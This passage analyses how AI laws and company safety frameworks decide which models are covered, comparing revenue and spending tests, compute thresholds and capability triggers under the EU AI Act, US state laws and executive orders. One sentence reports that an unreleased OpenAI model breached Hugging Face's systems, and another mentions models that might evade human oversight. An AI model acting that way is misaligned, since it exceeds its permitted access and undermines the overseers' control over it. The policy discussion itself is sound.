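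That month Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the states' figure, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, hire independent evaluators and certify each year that they had followed their safety framework. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually.

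On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the bill a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to the bill's compute threshold. He wrote the next day that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he complained that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb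 the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large amount of compute. An Nvidia H100 typically performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $14 million, which many startups could raise. But Anthropic's framework would apply to such a startup only if it also met the size condition, which the EconoTimes account of Sacks's remarks leaves out.

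Five invented developers show where the proposals differ. All the revenue figures are for AI products alone, and none of the companies has affiliates.

| Developer | State laws | Anthropic's framework | Carnegie paper's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a mid-sized model: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $80 million revenue, $200 million research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Startup with a frontier model: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $80 million revenue, $400 million research | Lower tier | Not covered | Not covered |
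| Laboratory with no sales: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion research | Lower tier | Covered | Covered |
| Software company with a mid-sized model: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $900 million revenue, $400 million research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Leading laboratory: 10^27 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion research | Upper tier | Covered | Covered |

The framework does not cover the startups in the first two rows, which are the companies Sacks says he wants to protect. His objection is stronger for the software company in the fourth row, which is far from the frontier. More companies like it will probably pass $500 million as AI sales grow, because the framework adjusts that figure only for inflation. Sacks's forecast, which he qualifies with "eventually," is therefore plausible for successful software companies but not for most of Silicon Valley, unless the bill drops the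 framework's size condition. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would address most of his objection and give up little oversight of the leading laboratories.

The framework would cover few companies today. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a critical article from a Chinese business site, lists five: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count may be slightly low, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models.

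Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the bill mostly for its weak enforcement powers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sees these limits as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Anthropic's experience of being named seems to have shaped its ideas about how government should treat large developers.

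Hashim reports that the draft would also override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If the bill uses the framework's criteria, the startup in the second row would lose its duties under state law and gain no federal ones. Congress could avoid this by adding a lower tier or leaving state duties on smaller developers in place. Cimino has promised to revise the language on overriding state law, which he called "not precise enough".

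### Whether large companies gain

Sacks's point about costs applies to any fixed duty. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 10 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 million but 1 percent for one earning $500 million. That is a reason to set a size trigger high, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high trigger reduces the pressure towards a market with only a few companies. A compute threshold alone does not protect small developers from this disproportionate cost.

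Huxiu argues that a challenger that crosses the size threshold has to pay for safety staff, outside evaluations and reporting, while Anthropic already has them and can use its reputation for safety to win contracts. This advantage is probably small while the duties are mainly reports and audits. A company with $500 million in sales is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. The states' lower tier also makes the jump in duties smaller, since a growing developer will already have had to publish reports on its models. Established companies would gain much more if the law required a licence before each release, because a challenger could lose months of sales while it waited.

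### Developers that a size line misses

Developers often build capable models well before they earn much revenue from them. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model in 2027, starts selling access that October, and earns $200 million that year and $3 billion in 2028. Because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, the company does not become a large frontier developer until January 2029, more than a year after its model went on sale.

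A laboratory that sells nothing and uses a very capable model only for its own research might never reach the upper tier. In California, it would then not have to tell the state about risks from internal use. Counting research spending fixes most of this, which is why Anthropic's framework fully covers the third developer in the table, while the state laws place it only in the lower tier. The states could add a spending test and keep their revenue test.

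A spending threshold also works better than a revenue threshold for charities and universities, which a revenue threshold can miss because they may have large budgets but little to sell. The Carnegie paper's sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spends enough, whether or not it makes money. Few universities could pay for a frontier training run today, so this gap is smaller in practice than the one for well-funded companies without products.

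Foreign developers are harder to regulate. SB 53's definitions are not limited to American companies, but a state has little power over a developer with no offices or assets in the country, and may not be able to check its accounts. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, and could make a similar claim to California. By the company's published figures, its V3 model, on which R1 was built, took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have fallen below both the states' threshold and Anthropic's regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. If a foreign vendor will not cooperate, the government's practical options are mostly to restrict its own purchases from the vendor and to restrict the app stores and hosting companies within its jurisdiction, as in the DeepSeek and TikTok measures.

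A small company might also build something dangerous. The most capable systems currently cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so their makers tend to be large or to have rich investors. But costs fall, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people make biological weapons. They argue that large developers would still need their own rules even then, because the newest risks would appear first in the most capable systems. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They are most confident in supporting heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who built the model used in an attack.

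## The case for training-compute thresholds

The three state laws pair their compute threshold with a revenue test. The European Union uses a compute threshold alone, so the same threshold applies to a startup, a university and a foreign laboratory with no sales. Supporters like compute thresholds mainly because a developer can work out before training begins whether a model will exceed them.

### Estimating training compute

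A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. For each token it makes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) and the backward pass takes about four. So training compute, C, is roughly six times the number of parameters, P, times the number of training tokens, D:

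C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters on each token, P should be the number used per token, called the active parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of California's 10^26. If the model had 2 trillion parameters in total and the developer mistakenly used that number, it would get 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that the model exceeded California's threshold too.

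Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. At the speed and price given earlier for Nvidia's H100, 20,000 chips would finish the example run in about 52 days for about $50 million.

The formula covers only pre-training, the long first run over general text. Afterwards developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which another model wrote. The EU counts many of these stages, and the European Commission has published the most detailed guide to what belongs in the total:

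| Computation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
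| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

Under this list, the computation that trained Osprey would not count toward the total for Osprey Mini, the small distilled model in the earlier invented example. Larkspur would have to count only the computation it used to generate Osprey's private outputs.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest case for these thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler favor counting only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and they thought it impractical to measure a model again after every adjustment, especially when other companies make many of them. But they cite estimates that changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers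 have also put far more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024, to train reasoning models like o1. The EU's broader count is harder to administer, but it now looks like the better choice.

### Compute as a first filter

The case for using compute as a stand-in for capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that as a model's training compute rises, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls quite smoothly. Useful abilities generally improve as loss falls, but less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

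Sudden jumps like this make compute a poor guide to exactly what a model can do. They are also a reason to examine the largest models closely, because nobody can be sure in advance which abilities they will have.

Heim and Koessler add several practical reasons. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. Developers know it early, because they plan how long they will use tens of thousands of chips before booking them. A government can therefore use compute to require strong security before training starts, when there are no weights to steal yet, whereas capability tests come too late for this.

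Outsiders can also partly check how much compute a developer used for training. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented to the developer and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the model's design or training data.

Finally, a high threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million at the prices above, so a startup or university department will not reach that scale by accident.

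Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter because it does not measure risk. They argue that cruder proxies should trigger lighter, more provisional duties. Crossing the threshold can justify notifying the government, testing the model and taking a few precautions that the developer may drop if the tests find nothing alarming.

Regulators already use filters like this in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. A platform that large is worth checking, even though it may turn out to be fairly harmless.

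A compute threshold can save a lot of testing. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, a thorough set of tests costs $1 million per model, and 30 of the models are above the threshold. Testing all of them would cost $1 billion, but testing only those 30 would cost $30 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the 970 untested models very rarely include a dangerous one.

Many AI rules don't need a training-compute threshold, because the harm they address has little to do with a model's scale. A small model that screens job applicants can discriminate as easily as a large one. Heim and Koessler would leave discrimination to rules about how people use AI, and copyright to rules that cover every general-purpose model.

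### How the EU AI Act applies its threshold

The EU AI Act follows this approach fairly closely. A developer must first determine whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because it performs too narrow a range of tasks.

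The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the threshold is expected to change with the technology.

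Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before pre-training starts, so the developer in the example would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how it reached that figure before it had a model. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, because later training may take the model over it.

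The developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and asks for evidence such as measured or forecast benchmark scores. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, since providing safeguards is one of the duties at issue. Those duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission has to send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no such notice before designating it a supply-chain risk.

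This right of rebuttal could become more important as models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In November 2026, David Sacks used a figure of about 10^27 FLOP to train a leading model. The developer in the example, whose model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, might well persuade the Commission that its model is much less capable than the leading ones.

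That would spare a company with an unremarkable model some work, but it could also exempt a dangerous model from the rules. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. A standard based on a fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, although regulators would have to agree on the list.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, taking account of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

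- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, training time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
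- the number of registered end users

The list combines several of the triggers discussed earlier, including tested capability and, through access to tools, something close to affordances. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A designation resembles a named listing because officials pick out one model, but they have to justify their choice under criteria that the developer could read beforehand. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

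The developer of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP must meet reporting and testing requirements and work to reduce the model's risks. According to the European Commission's note on its enforcement powers, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or ask for the model's withdrawal from the market. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and turns to the severe measures only if those fail.

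Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the compute threshold as more models pass it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

The United States had a national threshold before the EU did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they protected the model weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

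### How closely compute tracks risk

The best-known critic of these thresholds is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's summary of her argument for policymakers, argues that compute is only one source of capability, because developers can also improve a model with cleaner data, a better design or better fine-tuning. Even if two models are equally capable, one may be riskier because of its training data, its safeguards or where people use it. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors treat a newborn as at risk, where strong evidence links low weight to harm.

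One of Cohere's examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used only 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Llama also came out seven months later, when developers knew more about training. The example still counts against compute thresholds, because the better model used less compute, but much less strongly than the difference in parameters suggests.

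Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they argue that she misjudges what thresholds are for. Their argument holds for a threshold that triggers a duty to notify the government and run tests, but it would not justify a law that banned every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The harder problem for supporters is that models below the threshold may also be dangerous. If compute is the only trigger, nobody has to test these models, so regulators may not learn how often they are dangerous. The EU's power to designate models helps only if somebody notices the model and tells the Commission. Regulators could roughly estimate the error rate by testing a random sample of models below the threshold each year, which would cost far less than testing all of them.

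California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model, or "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The quotation comes from *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply published the following month by Transformer, an AI news publication.

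Transformer replied that somebody still has to decide which models to evaluate. If the law required tests of every new model, startups would have to pay for them even when their models were very unlikely to be dangerous, which would benefit the largest companies. The number of users could not determine which models to test, because nobody knows it until after release.

This argument is a good answer to the idea of dropping thresholds altogether. It is less convincing for specialised models, which may need little computation to become dangerous in one field. Biden's order covered some of these by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Other fields could have their own thresholds too, if experts can identify in advance which fields need them.

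Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 suggests that SB 1047's duties troubled him at least as much as its compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they started training a model, to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. SB 53, which he signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, keeps the same threshold but imposes lighter duties.

### Computation after training

Running a finished model, which is called inference, also takes computation. A forward pass needs about two operations per active parameter, so the model in the example uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, or 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If a customer has the model make 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and keep the best one, the total is 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. The result may be far better, especially on problems where a computer can check each attempt.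 At the chip speed and price used above, the extra computation costs about $11 (or somewhat more, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text). It doesn't change the model's training compute, which is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model below a threshold could therefore match one above it if it uses more computation when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and surely varies a lot from task to task. If it held for hacking or weapons design, neither the EU's threshold nor California's would cover the model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

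Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out the American state laws, but their threshold also counts only training and later modifications. Under the EU Act, however, the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to keep assessing the model's risks for as long as it is in use, which should include what it can do with more inference compute. The gap is therefore widest for models that never reach the threshold.

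Caputo raised a related worry in early 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs and were turning to reasoning models. He doubted that Article 51's threshold would capture this source of progress unless regulators stretched the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". The Commission's guidelines, published that July, partly addressed this worry by counting the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but they don't count the computation the model uses when it reasons for a customer.

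Transformer suggested that lawmakers could count inference compute as well. They could add up all the compute a model uses across its customers, but that total mostly measures popularity, and a harmless chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass any sensible threshold. They could instead count the compute used for each answer. But customers often choose that amount themselves, and anyone who downloads open weights can choose any amount they can pay for. The developer could not know the figure before training, so the rule would lose the main advantage of using compute.

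A more practical fix is to keep the threshold and change the tests that follow. Heim and Koessler already recommend that testers add fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out a model's full abilities. Testers could also give the model long reasoning times, many attempts and the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. The developer would then learn what a determined user with some money could get the model to do.

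That still leaves the models below the threshold that nobody tests. To find other ways to oversee them, Ansari reviews 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems while they run. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, and cloud companies could apply some of them to the models they serve, whatever the training compute. But none of the 20 was adequate against a government with advanced technical skills that runs the model itself, and monitoring by cloud companies does not cover a copy on someone's own computer. For open-weight models, at least, regulators would need to find out what a small model can do before its developer publishes the weights.

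## The case for testing capabilities directly

A rule triggered by what a model can do can cover small models that are dangerous. Suppose one company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, and another uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that fails every hacking test. The compute thresholds in Europe and California would miss the first model and cover the second. A rule triggered by hacking tests would cover only the first.

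A capability trigger can also reward a developer for making its model less dangerous. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from the training data. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Training compute presumably changed little and the developer was the same, so a compute threshold, a size trigger or a named listing would treat both versions alike.

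It is less clear how much credit Moonshot deserves. Kimi would be exempt from the rule with a threshold of 85 percent, but not with one of 80. The previous Kimi model scored 33 percent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement since then. It would help to know which tasks Kimi now fails, because losing the hardest steps of an attack matters more than losing a few easy ones. Moonshot has also published the weights, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

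The main drawback of a capability trigger is that someone has to test the models. In the earlier example, testing all 1,000 of a year's new models cost $1 billion. Developers therefore use cheaper checks to decide which models need full testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says staff can first look at a new version's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. Anthropic made a similar compromise in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which is meant to cover models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks" but would identify them by their training compute and their developers' revenue or spending.

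### From a threat to a decision

Most experience with capability triggers comes from frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers tie safeguards to the capability levels their models reach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Amazon and the South Korean company Naver. The details vary, but the process is similar enough for one invented example to show how it works.

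Larkspur, the developer of Kestrel, begins with a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for bottlenecks where AI would help most. Larkspur imagines a criminal gang that wants to shut down a regional water company and demand a ransom. The gang has money and patience, but none of its members know how to get from the company's office computers to the machines that run the pumps.

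Larkspur bases its capability level on that missing skill. Google defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm in a scenario like this. Larkspur decides that a model reaches the level if it can guide a gang that has no experts through the whole attack.

Larkspur can't test this on a real water company, so it builds 20 simulated networks and counts a model as reaching the level if it breaks into 14 of them. Its testers give the model hacking tools and plenty of time to reason, because a real gang would do the same.

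Larkspur also needs a safety margin because it runs the full test every six months, and its recent models have improved by about two networks a quarter. A model that breaks into 12 networks today could reach 14 well before the next test. Larkspur subtracts four networks for six months of progress and one more for tricks that outsiders might discover, and sets an alert at nine. Google's "alert thresholds" serve the same purpose. Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contained a fixed sixfold margin, but Anthropic dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing could not support such an exact figure.

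Larkspur's next model breaks into ten networks, which is above the alert but below the level, so staff study the results more closely and prepare safeguards. Security safeguards stop thieves from copying the weights. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get the model to do, for example by monitoring conversations, checking users' identities or training the model to refuse.

Finally, senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model has reached one of Google's critical levels, they must also have a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the release is safe enough.

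Google's staff assess what a model could do without safeguards before they assess what the safeguards achieve, so a filter that blocks hacking requests would help Larkspur satisfy the duty but would not take the model below the capability level. Removing hacking material from the training data could do so, if it weakened the model enough.

### Three companies' rules on cyberattacks

The leading developers disagree about how to define a cyber level and whether to have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the first model at the Critical level, restates that level in plain words. Google has one cyber level. The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

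| Framework and level | When a model reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google: cyber uplift level 1 | It offers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger security for the weights; safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before outside release |
| OpenAI: High | It removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | No release until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk |
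| OpenAI: Critical | It can "find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them" on many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human guidance | The same, and safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
| Anthropic: no cyber level | Not applicable | No safeguard tied to a cyber result |

OpenAI's Critical level requires the company to sufficiently minimise cyber risk while the model is still in development. Google also requires adequate security for the weights at that stage, but it requires its other safeguards against misuse only before outside release, not before internal use or further training. This difference matters because an unreleased model can still do damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that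 hosts AI models. Google covers some of this danger under a separate level for models that might evade human oversight.

None of these levels is a ban. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it was Critical, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger.

Google's framework also gives its staff considerable discretion. They may consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, on the grounds that one more such model adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them. Google recommends securing the model's weights against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It concedes that governments might want to steal a model this good at hacking, but argues that stronger protection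 would slow innovation too much when defenders can adapt.

The gap in Anthropic's policy is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, written for California's SB 53, that sorts cyber capabilities into tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has tiers for cyber offence. In practice, Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

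In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". So a company can respond to a dangerous capability without having promised to. But Anthropic's main policy doesn't state a level of cyber capability that outsiders could use to judge whether six weeks is long enough, or whether an earlier model should also have been delayed.

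### The US order on covered frontier models

A government can set the threshold for regulation itself. President Biden's order, since revoked, based it on training compute, while President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, used tested capability. Two months before Trump's order, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of flaws.

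The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that scores above a threshold on those tests is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order is slightly unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also designates each model, but a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.

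If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. The government also helps choose the partners, who get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order sets no limit on the partners' head start. Suppose a developer offers a model to the government on 1 March and gives it to partners on 31 March, after the full 30 days. If the partners have exclusive access for six weeks, the public gets the model on 12 May.

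Designation can also help defenders. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An official who thinks a model is dangerous in the wrong hands may want these organisations to have it as soon as possible.

However, the trigger is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also does not require anyone to submit a model. Moonshot, for instance, has little reason to show an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, even though American hackers can use its open weights.

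### What is known about the order in use

The deadline for defining covered frontier models was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents.

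The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models before release.

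Outsiders have very little on which to judge the order because the government doesn't have to publish its designations. Without them, outsiders can't work out how many models have passed the threshold, how long the reviews took or whether any developer refused to take part. In contrast, OpenAI published the level it gave Astra and the date of its decision.

Conner's title calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval before release, and developers can legally ignore it, so the argument for calling it licensing has to be that refusing would do them too much harm. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity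 resources or a place among the trusted partners. They also think the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the order, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Developers may also, therefore, not feel free to refuse when the same administration asks to see their next models.

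Even if developers feel pressure to cooperate, the order gives officials only up to 30 days' access and no veto, whereas a licensing system would let them keep a model off the market indefinitely. The strongest evidence for de facto licensing would be a developer that lost contracts after refusing access, or one that held back a finished model because officials objected. Without such a case, "de facto licensing" describes a reasonable worry better than an established practice.

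### Companies that set their own levels

Critics of frontier safety frameworks object that companies choose the levels that bind them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's latest revision, welcomes several changes but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". At Anthropic, the chief executive and another official make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Companies could set their levels too high, or talk themselves into accepting a risk because a launch is due.

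OpenAI's treatment of Astra is some evidence against the most cynical version of this objection. The company rated the model Critical, its own highest level, and limited access to the model's most powerful cyber tools. It also warned that the new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers dislike such interruptions. But a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is, so OpenAI's incentives were mixed.

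Outside assessors may catch a company that misapplies its capability threshold, though they don't choose the threshold. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that in November 2026 the company began letting four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report.

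Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. The objection is therefore a good one against self-regulation but not against capability triggers themselves, since a regulator could write the levels or approve the ones that companies propose.

### Vague levels

Google's cyber level depends on the words "severe" and "sufficient", so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached it. Anthropic (2026) admitted to a similar problem in February, when it reported that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

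Adding numbers to a capability threshold has limited benefits. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research can apply when AI helps to double the rate of AI progress. Applying it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, and the company concedes that the threshold has been difficult to use in practice. A required test score would be clearer, but attackers may find a method that the test leaves out. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, partly because such tests can miss new risks or give warnings too early.

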